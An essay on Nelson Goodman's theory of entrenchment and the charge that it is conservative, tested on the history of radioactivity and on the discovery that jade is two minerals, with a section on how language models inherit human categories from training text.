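# Goodman's entrenchment, the charge of conservatism, and AI systems that learn human categories

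## Goodman's riddle, his rule of entrenchment and the charge of conservatism

Entrenchment is a term from the theory of induction, the philosophical study of reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) introduced it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) for the standing that a word acquires when people make predictions with it. He used the idea to answer his "new riddle of induction", which is that one set of observations can support contradictory predictions, depending on the words that describe it. His answer was roughly that people may go on generalizing with the words they habitually use to generalize. Critics object that this is too conservative, because it would keep out all new concepts and make bad old ones permanent. The dispute now also matters in practice, because language models learn from text that people wrote in their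 established categories and may adopt the errors in those categories.

### Green and grue

A predicate is a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others, such as "green" or "is radioactive". Some predicates support generalization and others do not, and grammar does not show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* (2014) illustrates this with two inferences of the same form, from "this A is B" to "all As are Bs". Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us some reason to think that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think that every man in the room is one.

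This was bad news for a project that the philosopher Carl Hempel had taken up in the 1940s. Hempel wanted to define confirmation, the relation between a hypothesis and the evidence that supports it, from the form of sentences alone, much as logicians define deductive validity. As Carvalho (2018), in *Goodman e o projeto de uma definição construtiva de “indução válida”*, recounts, he started from a simple criterion: a black raven confirms "all ravens are black", a raven of another colour refutes it, and anything that is not a raven is neutral. Goodman's objection to definitions of this type was an invented predicate, "grue". Let *t* be some future moment, say the first of January 2050. Then:

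> A thing is grue if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.

An object can be grue without changing colour. An emerald that a jeweller examined in 2010 and found green is grue, and so is a sapphire that lies in the ground until 2051 and is blue the whole time.

Suppose gemologists have examined a thousand emeralds, all before *t*, and all of them were green. Each one was also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both have a thousand positive instances and no negative ones. But they make different predictions about the first emerald found after *t*, which will be green on the first hypothesis and blue on the second. Examining more stones before *t* does not help, since each green stone is an instance of both. The same thousand stones also support any hypothesis made by replacing blue with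 another colour in the definition of grue. Carvalho explains that, on Goodman's view, a definition of confirmation that allows this lets anything confirm anything.

The logician Rudolf Carnap had proposed that only purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions name no particular time or place, are fit for induction. This test seems to exclude "grue", which has a date in its definition, and to allow "green". Goodman answered that which predicates count as qualitative depends on the language one starts from. He introduced a companion predicate, "bleen", which is true of blue things examined before *t* and of green things not examined before *t*. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen".

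Later attempts met the same difficulty. Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein argued in 1960 that a painter can represent green with a single pigment but needs two for grue. Goodman replied that one picture can represent grue under an unusual convention, such as black and white cross-hatching, and that to forbid unusual conventions is to appeal to custom. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, finds in this exchange the real argument for entrenchment, which Goodman never quite spelled out in the book. The argument is that any mark supposed to single out the good predicates has some deviant reading on which the bad predicates have it too. Only the customary reading gives the right result, so the mark separates good predicates from bad only with the help of custom. Dorst uses this argument against Frank Jackson's 1975 proposal that "grue" fails because the emeralds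 in the evidence would not have been grue if nobody had examined them before *t*. Judging what would have happened requires a standard for which imagined situations most resemble the actual one, and speakers of "grue" would have a different standard.

The extent of the symmetry between the two languages is less clear than this suggests. The symmetry is easy to maintain for a world that contains only emeralds and two colours. Speakers of "grue" who also had to describe light, pigments and the chemistry of gems would need to rework those subjects too, and it is doubtful whether they would then disagree with anyone about a physical fact. Nobody has reworked science in this way, and a geologist has many chemical reasons to expect the next emerald to be green. But those reasons are themselves generalizations that use familiar predicates, so Goodman can ask the same question about them.

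### The overriding rule

Goodman saw his task as descriptive. In his view, an induction is justified when it conforms to the rules, and the rules are justified when they codify the inductions people accept. When a rule conflicts with an accepted induction, people revise one or the other until the two agree. John Rawls later named this procedure reflective equilibrium. Dorst stresses the importance of Goodman's descriptive aim. Goodman wanted an informative way of saying which predictions people treat as reasonable, and he thought no further question remained, whereas most philosophers want to know why it is reasonable to predict green.

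The rule concerns projection, Goodman's word for adopting a generalization after some of its cases have come out true and before anyone has examined the rest. A hypothesis or predicate is projectible if it is fit for that use. To be considered for projection, a hypothesis must be supported (it has at least one positive case), unviolated (it has no negative case so far) and unexhausted (some of its cases are still undetermined). The last condition is needed because once every case is determined, there is nothing left to predict.

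Many hypotheses that meet the three conditions conflict with one another. Goodman says two hypotheses conflict when they ascribe to the same thing two different predicates, only one of which actually applies to it, and neither hypothesis follows from the other together with the fact that both are supported, unviolated and unexhausted. The

 second requirement keeps a hypothesis from counting as a rival of its own consequences.

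Goodman applies entrenchment only after this. One hypothesis overrides another if the two conflict, the first is much better entrenched, and the first does not conflict with a hypothesis that is better entrenched still. Dorst compares the hypotheses one predicate at a time. In "all emeralds are green", the two predicates are "emerald" and "green". The winning hypothesis has a much better entrenched predicate in one position and a predicate at least as well entrenched in the other. The rule gives no number for "much" and is meant for large differences.

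The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formally defines three possible verdicts on a hypothesis. It is projectible if it meets the three conditions and something overrides every hypothesis that conflicts with it. It is unprojectible if it fails one of the conditions or a rival overrides it. It is nonprojectible if it and a conflicting hypothesis both meet the conditions and nothing overrides either, as might happen with two newly coined predicates.

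Before *t*, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" each have a thousand positive cases and no negative ones, and some emeralds are still in the ground, so both hypotheses meet the conditions. They conflict because an emerald that nobody examines before *t* cannot be both green and grue. Both have "emerald" as their first predicate, so they tie on that comparison. They differ in the second predicate, because people have used "green" for centuries to make predictions about leaves, unripe fruit, old copper and much else, and have never used "grue" to predict anything. "All emeralds are green" therefore overrides "all emeralds are grue" and, if no other rival remains, is projectible. Dorst aptly calls entrenchment a tiebreaker. The tie ends after *t*, when the first new emerald examined will violate at least one of the hypotheses.

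### Earned and borrowed entrenchment

Strictly speaking, entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out, and only loosely to the word. Every projection people have made with "green", "vert", "grün" or any other predicate true of exactly the same things counts towards the entrenchment of that class. A new word for an old class therefore inherits the class's whole record. If people keep a word but change the class it stands for, the old record does not simply carry over to the new class.

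Only projections count toward a predicate's record. "Grue" has appeared in print many times since Goodman coined it, nearly always in discussions of induction, but hardly anyone has ever predicted anything with it. Goodman admitted that the line between projective and other uses is inexact, and Dorst notes that in replying to Barker and Achinstein, Goodman wrote as if entrenchment were just familiarity. Dorst therefore drops the restriction to projections. It seems worth keeping here because it means that people have to make predictions with a new predicate for it to gain standing.

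Goodman distinguished a predicate's earned entrenchment, which comes from its own record, from its inherited entrenchment, which comes from its parent predicates. A parent predicate is true of classes, including the class that the newer predicate picks out. For example, people may never have predicted anything about the marbles in bag B. But "bagful of marbles" is true of that class and of many others like it, and people have often generalized about bagfuls. "Marble in bag B" therefore ranks above a predicate that picks out an arbitrary scatter of marbles from all over the country, which has no well-entrenched parent. Inherited entrenchment only decides between predicates whose earned entrenchment is about equal.

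The same bags of marbles also illustrate what Goodman called an overhypothesis. Suppose there is a stack of twenty bags. Someone has emptied nine of them, and each held marbles of a single colour: some bags were all red, some all white, some all blue. This person then draws one marble from a tenth bag, B, and it is red. That marble is the only direct evidence for the hypothesis that every marble in B is red. The marbles from the other nine bags are not instances of the hypothesis, since none of them came from B, but they matter because they support the overhypothesis "every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour". Its predicates are parents of those in the narrower hypothesis: "bagful in the stack" is true of the marbles in B taken together, and "uniform in colour" is true of the class of red things. Support for the overhypothesis makes the hypothesis about B more credible. Had each of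 the nine bags held a mixture, they would have supported "every bagful in the stack is mixed in colour", and the hypothesis about B would have become much less credible, even with the same red marble drawn from B.

An overhypothesis must itself be projectible, and a specific one carries more weight than a general one, so knowledge about this stack of bags outweighs knowledge about bags in general. Through overhypotheses, evidence about quite different things can support a hypothesis whose predicates have rarely been used before, or count against one whose predicates have been used often. A critic who treats Goodman's theory as only a count of past uses leaves out the role of overhypotheses.

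### Two complaints under one name

The charge of conservatism bundles together two complaints, which need different answers.

One objection is that the rule blocks good new predicates. A new predicate has almost no record of past use. If a hypothesis that uses it conflicts with one in older terms, and both fit the evidence, the rule favors the older terms. On this view, a scientist with a better way of sorting things ought to lose the argument every time until the evidence refutes the rival hypothesis.

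The other complaint is that the rule gives no way to retire bad old predicates, that is, to stop projecting with them, whether or not their names survive. Consider "born under Saturn", which picks out a definite class of people and which astrologers used to make predictions for many centuries. When a hypothesis about people born under Saturn turns out false, it is violated and drops out, but the predicate remains. Goodman's definition does not limit the record to projections that succeeded, so "born under Saturn" keeps its full entrenchment in every later hypothesis. The theory therefore explains how people give up a generalization, but not how they give up a way of classifying.

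Goodman saw the danger to new predicates himself, and in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* he argued that his rule does not exclude a predicate for being unfamiliar. Published attacks on the theory have often relied on counterexamples rather than on this danger. Howard Kahane's *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) gave some counterexamples to the theory as a whole and others to particular parts that it cannot do without. Andrzej Zabludowski produced a series of ingenious cases between 1974 and 1982, and Goodman and Joseph Ullian replied to them. Dorst finds that other rigorous arguments against the theory are rare, and that most opposition is a general feeling that a history of use is too accidental to be the basis of an inductive logic. The charge of conservatism draws on this feeling, and it is better tested on real cases of conceptual change than on invented predicates.

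Goodman allowed that categories change. In what he called an oversimple summary, Goodman (1984) wrote that the adoption of a category in inductive practice results from "inertia modified by invention". The phrase does not specify when invention should override inertia. The same passage also makes the complaint about old predicates harder to answer. If a category is right because it is entrenched, it is difficult to say what could be wrong with an entrenched one. Yet the critic of astrology wants to say that "born under Saturn" was a bad basis for prediction even when everyone used it.

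Goodman might have drawn an answer from two sources. One is his teacher C. I. Lewis, who held that people devise concepts for a purpose and replace those that fail with corrected ones that take account of the failure. Dorst thinks Goodman's own view is close to this, with predicates in place of concepts. But failure is central to Lewis's account, and the count of projections leaves it out. The other source is Goodman's general doctrine of definition. Carvalho points out that for Goodman a good definition may depart from ordinary usage where science gains by it, and gives the example of "fish", which many people apply to whales but biologists do not. A definition of valid induction could likewise exclude some inductions that people habitually make. But the grounds for excluding them would be theoretical, such as coherence and explanatory power, which raises the question of how much entrenchment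 would still contribute.

### Was it luck?

One objection is that entrenchment seems accidental. People might have fallen into the habit of predicting with "grue" instead of "green". It looks like luck that they didn't, and the theory doesn't explain why the habit should have settled on the right predicates.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* Goodman replied that certain predicates became right by becoming entrenched, whereas the objection supposes that they were right to begin with and then became entrenched by luck. He still held this view almost thirty years later, when he wrote that the rightness of categories "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment". The critic may instead mean that it would be luck if predictions with entrenched predicates came true. Goodman granted this, since nothing guarantees that they will, and the emeralds may turn out to be grue when *t* arrives.

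This is consistent but unsatisfying, because even if habit settles which inductions are valid, one would still like to know why the habit formed around "green". Carvalho reports a 1994 proposal by Ian Hacking that a description of induction should draw on information about why some predicates became entrenched, as well as which ones did. Goodman had met similar suggestions before. Judith Thomson argued in 1966 that projectible predicates are distinguished by being observational. Goodman thought she was mistaken, but added that if she had been right, she would have supplied a psychological explanation of the facts of entrenchment, which his theory could accept without changing. He repeated the point in 1972 about psychological proposals in general. His definition of valid induction did not depend on why some categories became entrenched and others did not.

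He also doubted that such an explanation would turn up. W. V. Quine had suggested that people share an innate sense of similarity, which natural selection shaped to match the groupings that matter in nature. Goodman objected that up to now green and grue would have served an animal equally well, so selection could not have favored one over the other. As Dorst reads him, he also argued that an innate tendency to favor certain classes requires those classes to share some feature, and that this feature would itself be the criterion of projectibility that everybody had failed to find. In his view, that left "chance choices sanctified by habit".

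The claim that selection had no evidence to work with seems too hasty. Some predicates are built like "grue" but with a date that has passed, such as one that applies to things that are green if examined before 1950 and blue if not. Anyone who projected that predicate in 1940 would soon have been wrong about emeralds. There is a similar predicate for every past date, and projecting any of them would have led to false predictions, while projecting "green" did not. So the record of "green" is at least partly a record of success, and to that extent its selection was more than chance. Goodman could answer that these failures count against a predicate whose date has not arrived only if one generalizes from the old dated predicates to the new one, and that generalization will have deviant rivals too. Dorst constructs such a rival to Goodman's own rule, using the term "protoprojectible" for a hypothesis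 that is projectible before a certain date and unprojectible afterwards. Until that date, everything that supports "well entrenched hypotheses are projectible" equally supports "well entrenched hypotheses are protoprojectible", and preferring the former because "projectible" is better entrenched begs the question.

The search for an explanation may therefore never reach a final answer to "grue". It does better with categories that people have actually used and fought over, because their results usually differ. A category may have become entrenched because predictions with it kept succeeding, because it was convenient to apply, or because it suited the people who did the classifying. These histories give very different reasons for keeping the category, but they can all look the same in Goodman's count.

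### What a language model takes over

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. That corpus is full of people's past projections. Field guides, textbooks, repair manuals and medical advice all extend what their writers found in some cases to the rest, using the writers' own categories. A model gets better at predicting such text by continuing it as people would have, and in this way it takes over their categories. Suppose the model is then given a fact that was not in the corpus, for example that robins and sparrows have a newly described enzyme. If it expects the enzyme in other birds more readily than in lizards or bats, the likely reason is that people in the corpus reasoned about animals in that way. A model that learns from images can acquire human categories similarly, from the labels that people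 attached to the images.

Nothing here requires the model to apply Goodman's rule, and there are reasons to expect differences. The training objective treats all text alike. A treatise that predicts someone's temperament from the planets, a history of astrology and a joke about horoscopes all contain the words "born under Saturn", but only the treatise uses them to make a projection. Goodman separated projection from mere use, and which of the two has more effect on a model is an empirical question. The corpus also records people arguing against categories and giving them up, which Goodman's count leaves out. A model can learn from this record that a category is discredited, and say so when asked, yet still use the category to generalize from known cases to new ones when nobody has raised the subject.

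Dorst's main argument against Goodman applies here too. Entrenchment belongs to classes, so measuring it requires finding out which class past speakers picked out with a word. But everything that anyone called "green" before *t* was also grue, and any explanation in words uses further general terms that are open to the same doubt. Dorst compares this to a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Kripke invented a function, "quus", which agrees with addition on every sum a given person has worked out so far but differs afterwards, and he asked what makes it true that the person meant "plus". Dorst concludes that facts about entrenchment are no easier to discover than facts about which classes matter in nature. A training corpus that ends before *t* likewise fits both "green" and "grue". If a model continues with "green", the cause is both the text and whatever the model's architecture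 and training procedure make easy to learn. A grouping that looks human in a model's answers may therefore owe less to human text than it seems to, which one can test by changing the text while keeping the training procedure the same.

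## Radioactivity: how a new predicate earns its place

Goodman supplied a test case for the complaint that his rule keeps out new predicates. In the fourth chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he named "is radioactive" and "conducts electricity" as useful predicates that were once new. Radioactivity is a good test case because the people who introduced the word published what they measured, when they measured it and what they predicted from it.

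### From uranium rays to radioactivity

In 1896 the French physicist Henri Becquerel discovered that a salt of uranium gives off rays that can pass through opaque materials. The rays also make air conduct electricity. Marie Curie, then a doctoral student in Paris, used this effect to look for other substances that emit such rays. She spread a powdered sample over one of two metal plates set three centimetres apart, put 100 volts across the plates and measured the current through the air between them.

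She published her readings in April 1898 in *Rays emitted by compounds of uranium and of thorium*. Uranium metal gave 24 trillionths of an ampere. Thorium oxide gave 22 in a thin layer and 53 in a thick one, and thorium sulfate gave 8. Most of the other substances she tried were at least a hundred times weaker than uranium. Gerhard Schmidt had independently reported the activity of thorium a few weeks earlier.

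Two uranium minerals were more active than uranium. One sample of pitchblende, an ore of uranium, gave 83, and natural chalcolite, a phosphate of uranium and copper, gave 52. When Curie made chalcolite from pure ingredients, it gave only 9. She suspected that the natural minerals contained an unknown element much more active than uranium. Later that year she and her husband Pierre announced such an element, polonium, in *On a New Radioactive Substance Contained in Pitchblende*, whose title includes the new word "radioactive". In December they and Gustave Bémont announced radium in *On a New, Strongly Radio-active Substance Contained in Pitchblende*.

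Nobody yet knew what caused the rays. In 1902 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy argued that radioactivity accompanies the change of one element into another. They had separated a highly active substance from thorium and called it thorium X. Over the following weeks the thorium X lost its activity, and the thorium regained its own at the same rate. They concluded that thorium was steadily turning into thorium X. Chemists had held for about a century that atoms of one element never change into atoms of another.

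### What the rule removes

Goodman begins his defence by pointing out that his overriding rule rejects only hypotheses, never predicates. It rejects a hypothesis in new terms only when a much better entrenched hypothesis conflicts with it. Goodman compared this to an economic policy that lets entrenched capital protect itself but requires it to leave room for free enterprise.

A new predicate may also have more standing than it seems to, because it shares the record of any older expression for the same class. The Curies' polonium paper opens by describing certain minerals as very active in "the emission of Becquerel rays". In 1898 the things that emitted Becquerel rays were the things the Curies called radioactive, so the new word kept the older phrase's record. But that record was short, because a few physicists had spent only two years extending what they found in some uranium compounds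 to others.

The worth of such a record is hard to judge. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, asks whether an experiment he can repeat at home thousands of times a day should count as much as one that took twenty years to prepare at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Goodman's theory doesn't settle this, and for a young predicate, a few projections more or less may determine whether it counts as entrenched.

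Nor can one lengthen the record by including what people knew about all substances that make air conduct electricity, because that is a different class. White phosphorus has a strong effect of this kind, but Curie set it apart because red phosphorus and the phosphates do not have the effect, whereas uranium and thorium were active in every compound she tried. Carmen Giunta's notes to the English translation add a reason from Curie's dissertation: white phosphorus oxidizes as it acts on the air, while uranium undergoes no chemical change that anyone could detect. Without this second reason, a critic could say that Curie had simply excluded the case that spoiled her pattern.

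Goodman also said that a new predicate can inherit entrenchment from its parent predicates and build up its own record as people go on projecting it. He did not work through the example of radioactivity to see whether these two sources of standing are enough. The rest of this section does so, using rival hypotheses that are reconstructions, not Goodman's own.

### A rival for thorium

By April 1898, Curie had tested thorium oxide, thorium sulfate and several minerals that contain thorium, and all of them were active. Nobody had tested the remaining thorium compounds. The hypothesis "all thorium compounds are radioactive" was therefore supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and Curie projected it when she wrote that the compounds of thorium are very active.

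The new hypothesis had no eligible rival in the old vocabulary. "No thorium compound gives off rays" was already false of the oxide. "Every untested thorium compound gives off no rays" could still have been true, but it had no positive case, because a compound stops being untested once someone tests it. Neither hypothesis meets Goodman's conditions, however familiar its words are, so the conservatism objection in its simplest form fails here.

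The difficulty comes from other new predicates. Goodman conceded that when a predicate has almost no entrenchment, one can usually contrive a conflicting hypothesis whose predicates have just as little. Neither hypothesis then overrides the other, and neither is projectible. Curie's table makes it easy to contrive one for thorium, because every thorium material in it contains oxygen. Define a new predicate:

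> A thing is oxyactive if and only if it either contains oxygen and is radioactive, or contains no oxygen and is not radioactive.

Everything that supported "all thorium compounds are radioactive" in April 1898 also supported "all thorium compounds are oxyactive". The first hypothesis implies that dry thorium chloride, which contains no oxygen, gives off rays, and the second implies that it does not. Nobody had projected "oxyactive", but "radioactive" had only two years of use, and Goodman meant his rule for large differences in entrenchment. If two years are too few, the rule favors neither hypothesis and so does not justify Curie's statement about thorium.

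"Oxyactive" is an odd predicate, but unlike "grue" it contains no date, and a chemist in 1898 could have taken the idea behind it seriously. The effect of phosphorus on the air, for example, depended on its chemical form.

A parent predicate could break the tie. One candidate is "class of things that all give off the same kind of emission", which is true by definition of the class of radioactive things. It is also true of the class of phosphorescent things and the class of things with a particular smell, and people had long generalized about classes like these. It is not true of the class of oxyactive things, because that class includes both thorium oxide, which gives off rays, and pure copper, which contains no oxygen and gives off none. Since the two predicates have about equal earned records, the entrenchment that "radioactive" borrows from this parent makes it the better entrenched of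 the two. The same parent also favours "radioactive" over a predicate modelled on "grue", such as "radioactive if someone measures it before 1900, and otherwise not radioactive".

Resting the whole case on a parent predicate would be unwise, because parents are easy to find. Chemists had also generalized about classes in which the presence of oxygen makes the difference, and a defender of "oxyactive" could claim one of those as its parent. An overhypothesis gives better support because it brings in evidence. Curie had tested uranium as a metal and in its oxides, an acid and several salts. A family, here, is a metal together with all the compounds in which it is the only metal. The whole uranium family was active, which supports the overhypothesis "every family is uniform in whether it is radioactive". The rival overhypothesis, "every family is uniform in whether it is oxyactive", is false.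 Uranium oxide is oxyactive, but uranium metal is not, because it is active without containing oxygen.

None of the uranium samples is a positive case of either hypothesis about thorium, yet they make the first more credible but not the second. Giunta points out that uranium has very different chemical properties in these samples, so their agreement was far from obvious in advance. Curie also measured how much of the radiation passed through a sheet of aluminium 0.01 mm thick. The fraction was 0.2 for uranium metal and several of its compounds, and 0.4 for the oxide and the sulfate of thorium in layers of equal thickness. An early survey, *Recent research on radioactivity*, generalized these results into the law that radioactivity accompanies the atoms of uranium and thorium wherever they are, in proportion to the amount of the metal.

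Curie thus established the new predicate with the help of old ones such as "metal" and "compound". Stone, in *On Scientific Method as a Method for Testing the Legitimacy of Concepts*, argues that science tests concepts in general this way. A theory that introduces a concept has to predict a pattern in data that scientists describe with existing concepts. In the simplest case the pattern is a gap, and if cases turn up all across it, the new concept's boundary is arbitrary. Curie's readings had such a gap, with the compounds of uranium and thorium on one side and nearly everything else on the other. Compounds of cerium, niobium and tantalum gave weak readings in between, but her dissertation no longer listed these elements as active, and Giunta thinks that traces of more active elements explain the readings. A gap like this does not affect Goodman's count of projections, although it is a much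 better reason to trust a new predicate than how often people have used it.

Later use began to give "radioactive" a record of its own almost at once. The Curies predicted that the excess activity of pitchblende came from an unknown element, followed the activity through successive chemical separations, and found two new elements. By 1904 the word was in the title of an English edition of Marie Curie's thesis, *Radio-active Substances*.

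The appeal to later use does not defend the rule, though. Goodman counts every actual projection, whether or not his rule allowed it at the time. If the rule does not license a new predicate's first projections, the predicate can become entrenched only because people projected it anyway. The objection therefore succeeds, but only against a predicate that has almost no record, no well-entrenched parent and no overhypothesis to support its use. "Radioactive" had more support than that from the start, and most new scientific predicates probably do too, since scientists tend to define them with existing instruments and classifications.

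### When the new claim contradicts an old one

"All thorium compounds are radioactive" contradicted nothing that chemists firmly believed, but Rutherford and Soddy's 1902 claim did. Put simply, they claimed that thorium atoms turn into atoms of another element, while the old belief was that the atoms of an element never change. Entrenchment doesn't decide between these two hypotheses because, worded this way, they are never candidates at the same time. The new one lacks support and may not be projected until it has a positive case, and its first positive case, a thorium atom that has changed, violates the old one. The rule doesn't stop anyone from testing the new hypothesis before then, because it concerns what people adopt, not what they investigate.

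For a real contest, one has to word the new claim so that the old evidence supports it too. This is possible if the hypotheses are about processes instead of atoms:

> **Permanence:** No process changes the elements in a sample.
>
> **Exception:** No process changes the elements in a sample, unless the sample gives off Becquerel rays, in which case some of its atoms turn into atoms of another element.

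Before 1902 chemists had analysed the products of many combustions and other reactions, and each reaction was a positive case of both hypotheses. The two hypotheses differed only about radioactive samples, and nobody had determined what was happening to the atoms in those samples.

Under the rule, Permanence overrides Exception during this period because chemists had been projecting "leaves the elements as they were" for about a century and had never projected the longer predicate with its exception. But Exception was much closer to the truth, so the objection is right that the rule can select an old, false hypothesis over a new, true one as long as the evidence fits both.

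This does not mean that chemists should have chosen differently. The same combustions equally supported an exception for samples heavier than a ton, or for experiments performed on a Sunday. The positive cases alone gave no reason to prefer the exception about rays, and Curie did not choose it in April 1898. To explain the radiation, she suggested that all space might be full of very penetrating rays that only the heaviest elements, such as uranium and thorium, can absorb. This was a wrong but reasonable attempt to explain a strange new fact without giving up the permanence of atoms.

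Still, the question of where the energy came from was a reason to take the exception about rays more seriously than the one about Sundays. Uranium kept giving off energy with no visible change, whereas a fire uses up its fuel and a battery runs down. Goodman's theory can account for this with an overhypothesis, such as that everything that gives off energy undergoes some change. But this overhypothesis is too general to provide much support, and it doesn't specify what the change might be. In 1900 it was a good reason to look for a change in the atoms, but only weak evidence that there was one.

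If thorium had turned into a different element in the thorium X experiments, Permanence had a counterexample, and a century of use no longer counted in its favor.

But a defender of Permanence could deny that this was a counterexample by claiming that thorium X was only an impurity. The purified thorium should then have stayed weak, but it recovered. The defender could instead claim that thorium X was another form of thorium, as red phosphorus is another form of phosphorus. But thorium X behaved differently from thorium in chemical separations, and it produced a radioactive gas that did not react with anything. The defender could still save either claim by adding a further assumption. Scorzato bases his version of the conservatism charge on such moves. He argues that an old model with many ad hoc corrections would be better entrenched than a simple and accurate new one, and that Goodman's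 theory would therefore lead us to choose the wrong model.

Scorzato's charge is only partly right. It concerns how often people have used a hypothesis, whereas Goodman counted how often they had projected a predicate, or any other predicate that applies to the same class of things. A correction that changes the class therefore loses the old record. "Permanent unless radioactive" was as new in 1902 as anything in Rutherford and Soddy's theory, so the rule would give it no advantage. The charge does hold for corrections that keep the predicates and blame the sample or the instrument. "Contains an impurity" is a very well entrenched predicate in chemistry, and often a correct diagnosis. The Curies had discovered polonium and radium by looking for an unsuspected ingredient in pitchblende. The rule doesn't exclude any single excuse of this sort, and it cannot count how many excuses a hypothesis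 has needed.

Scorzato's own method compares the old theory, together with all the corrections it needs, with the new theory and its corrections. If the two are equally accurate, he prefers the one with the simpler assumptions. One failed experiment seldom decides between them, but one theory may come to need many more corrections than the other. This explains better than Goodman's account how chemists could reasonably stop defending Permanence. The method requires a measure of simplicity that a clever choice of words cannot manipulate, and Scorzato tries to provide one by restricting which quantities a theory may treat as directly measurable.

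Chemists gave up Permanence but kept its predicates. They continued to classify substances by their elements and to project a narrower hypothesis, that chemical reactions leave the elements unchanged, which had kept its positive cases and acquired no negative ones. The radioactivity case therefore provides little evidence about the other half of the conservatism objection, that the rule cannot explain how people retire bad categories. Stone finds the same omission in the whole tradition descending from Carnap, which he thinks explained how science forms concepts but neglected how it destroys them.

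## Jade: one name for two minerals

Europeans had long taken jade to be one kind of stone, but in the 1860s chemical analysis showed that it was two. This evidence counted against the category itself, unlike the evidence in the case of the chemical elements. Jade is therefore a better test of the complaint that Goodman's rule cannot explain how people give up a bad category.

### What the analyses showed

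Chinese carvers worked the mineral now called nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite from Burma reached them in quantity in the eighteenth century. The word "jade" comes from *piedra de ijada*, "stone of the flank", the name Spaniards in sixteenth-century Central America gave to a green stone that people there used for pains in the side. A Latin name for the same stone, *lapis nephriticus* or "kidney stone", became "nephrite", although the Central American stone was mostly jadeite. Europeans then used "jade" for carvings from China as well.

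The French mineralogist Alexis Damour analysed white jade from Asia in 1846 and found a silicate of calcium and magnesium. In 1863 he analysed green jade from Burma and found a silicate of sodium and aluminium. He named this second mineral jadeite. Modern values for the two are:

| | Jadeite | Nephrite |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | NaAlSi₂O₆ | Ca₂(Mg,Fe)₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂ |
| Mineral group | pyroxene | amphibole |
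| Density (g/cm³) | about 3.3 | about 2.95 |
| Hardness (Mohs scale) | 6.5 to 7 | 6 to 6.5 |

The confusion lasted because both minerals occur in green and white, both take a high polish, and a scratch test barely separates them. Both are also unusually hard to break because their crystals interlock tightly. Density distinguishes them better. A 100-gram piece of jadeite displaces about 30 cubic centimetres of water, and a piece of nephrite of the same weight displaces about 34.

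### Fifty stones

Imagine a collector in 1840 who owns fifty pieces of jade, all from Burma and all in fact jadeite. He measures their densities, and every value is close to 3.3. Two generalizations fit his results:

> **Wide:** All jade has a density near 3.3.
>
> **Narrow:** All jadeite has a density near 3.3.

Nobody had the word "jadeite" in 1840, but suppose for the comparison that the collector has some word for that class. Narrow is true and Wide is false. Does Goodman's rule give him any reason to accept only Narrow?

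Both hypotheses meet the preliminary conditions. Each has fifty positive cases and no known negative ones, since the collector has never measured a piece of nephrite. Neither is exhausted, because plenty of jade of both kinds is still unmeasured.

Entrenchment matters only if the two hypotheses conflict, and they don't. Conflicting hypotheses must ascribe different predicates to the same thing, but these two ascribe the same one, "has a density near 3.3". Goodman also requires that neither hypothesis follow from the other. All jadeite is jade, so if all jade has a density near 3.3, then all jadeite does. Neither hypothesis can therefore override the other, even though "jade" is much better entrenched than "jadeite".

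Wide would still be in trouble if it conflicted with something better entrenched. "All nephrite has a density near 2.95" does conflict with it, but has no positive case yet and so is not a candidate. One can build a candidate by putting both minerals into a single claim:

> **Split:** Every piece of jade either is jadeite and has a density near 3.3, or is not jadeite and has a density near 2.95.

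All fifty stones are positive cases of Split, which is also roughly true. But people had long projected simple densities for metals and minerals, and nobody had ever projected Split's long predicate. Wide therefore overrides Split, as Permanence overrode Exception before 1902.

Preferring Split in 1840 would have been a wild guess, though, so it is hard to fault the rule for rejecting it. The collector needed a rule that would permit him to believe Narrow and discourage him from going further, but this rule does only the first. The result is odd even by Goodman's own standards, because the collector may not directly project "All nephrite has a density near 3.3", which has no positive case, but may project Wide, which implies it.

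### What other stones and other names suggest

Goodman also appeals to overhypotheses, more general hypotheses that make a narrower one more or less credible. In the case of jade, some overhypotheses support the narrower hypothesis and others count against it.

Suppose the collector has also measured quartz, calcite and galena. Pure samples of quartz all have a density near 2.65, those of calcite near 2.7 and those of galena near 7.5. This supports the overhypothesis "every mineral is uniform in density". If jade is a mineral, the overhypothesis makes Wide more credible. The evidence about quartz and the overhypothesis are both good, but the assumption that jade is one mineral is wrong, and none of these measurements tests it.

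A collector who knew the history of gem names would have been more careful. For centuries "ruby" covered red spinel, with a density near 3.6, as well as red corundum, with a density near 4.0. Dealers sold yellow quartz as "topaz", although topaz is about a third denser than quartz. These cases support an overhypothesis such as "every gem name that people apply by colour is mixed in density", which makes Wide less credible. The same claim about all gem names would be false, because "diamond" names a class of uniform density. Even with the restriction to colour, someone would have to check the other names before relying on the overhypothesis.

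Goodman's preference for the more specific overhypothesis is little help here, because minerals and gem names overlap and neither group contains the other. Which overhypothesis deserves more weight depends on whether "jade" is more like "quartz" or more like the old "ruby", and Damour's analyses settled that question.

### Giving up a claim and giving up a category

The rule works well once someone measures a nephrite bowl and gets 2.95. That measurement is a negative case for Wide, so Wide is eliminated, however long people have talked about jade. The measurement doesn't affect Narrow. Wide no longer overrides Split, so a collector with enough nephrite to measure may come to project Split.

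But "jade", like "born under Saturn", keeps its full entrenchment. Suppose the collector next measures how strongly his fifty stones bend light. They all have a refractive index near 1.66, so he projects "all jade has a refractive index near 1.66". The rule allows this for the same reasons as before, and he is wrong again, because nephrite's is about 1.61. He could go through every physical property in this way, and each time the rule would remove the false hypothesis only after somebody had measured a piece of nephrite.

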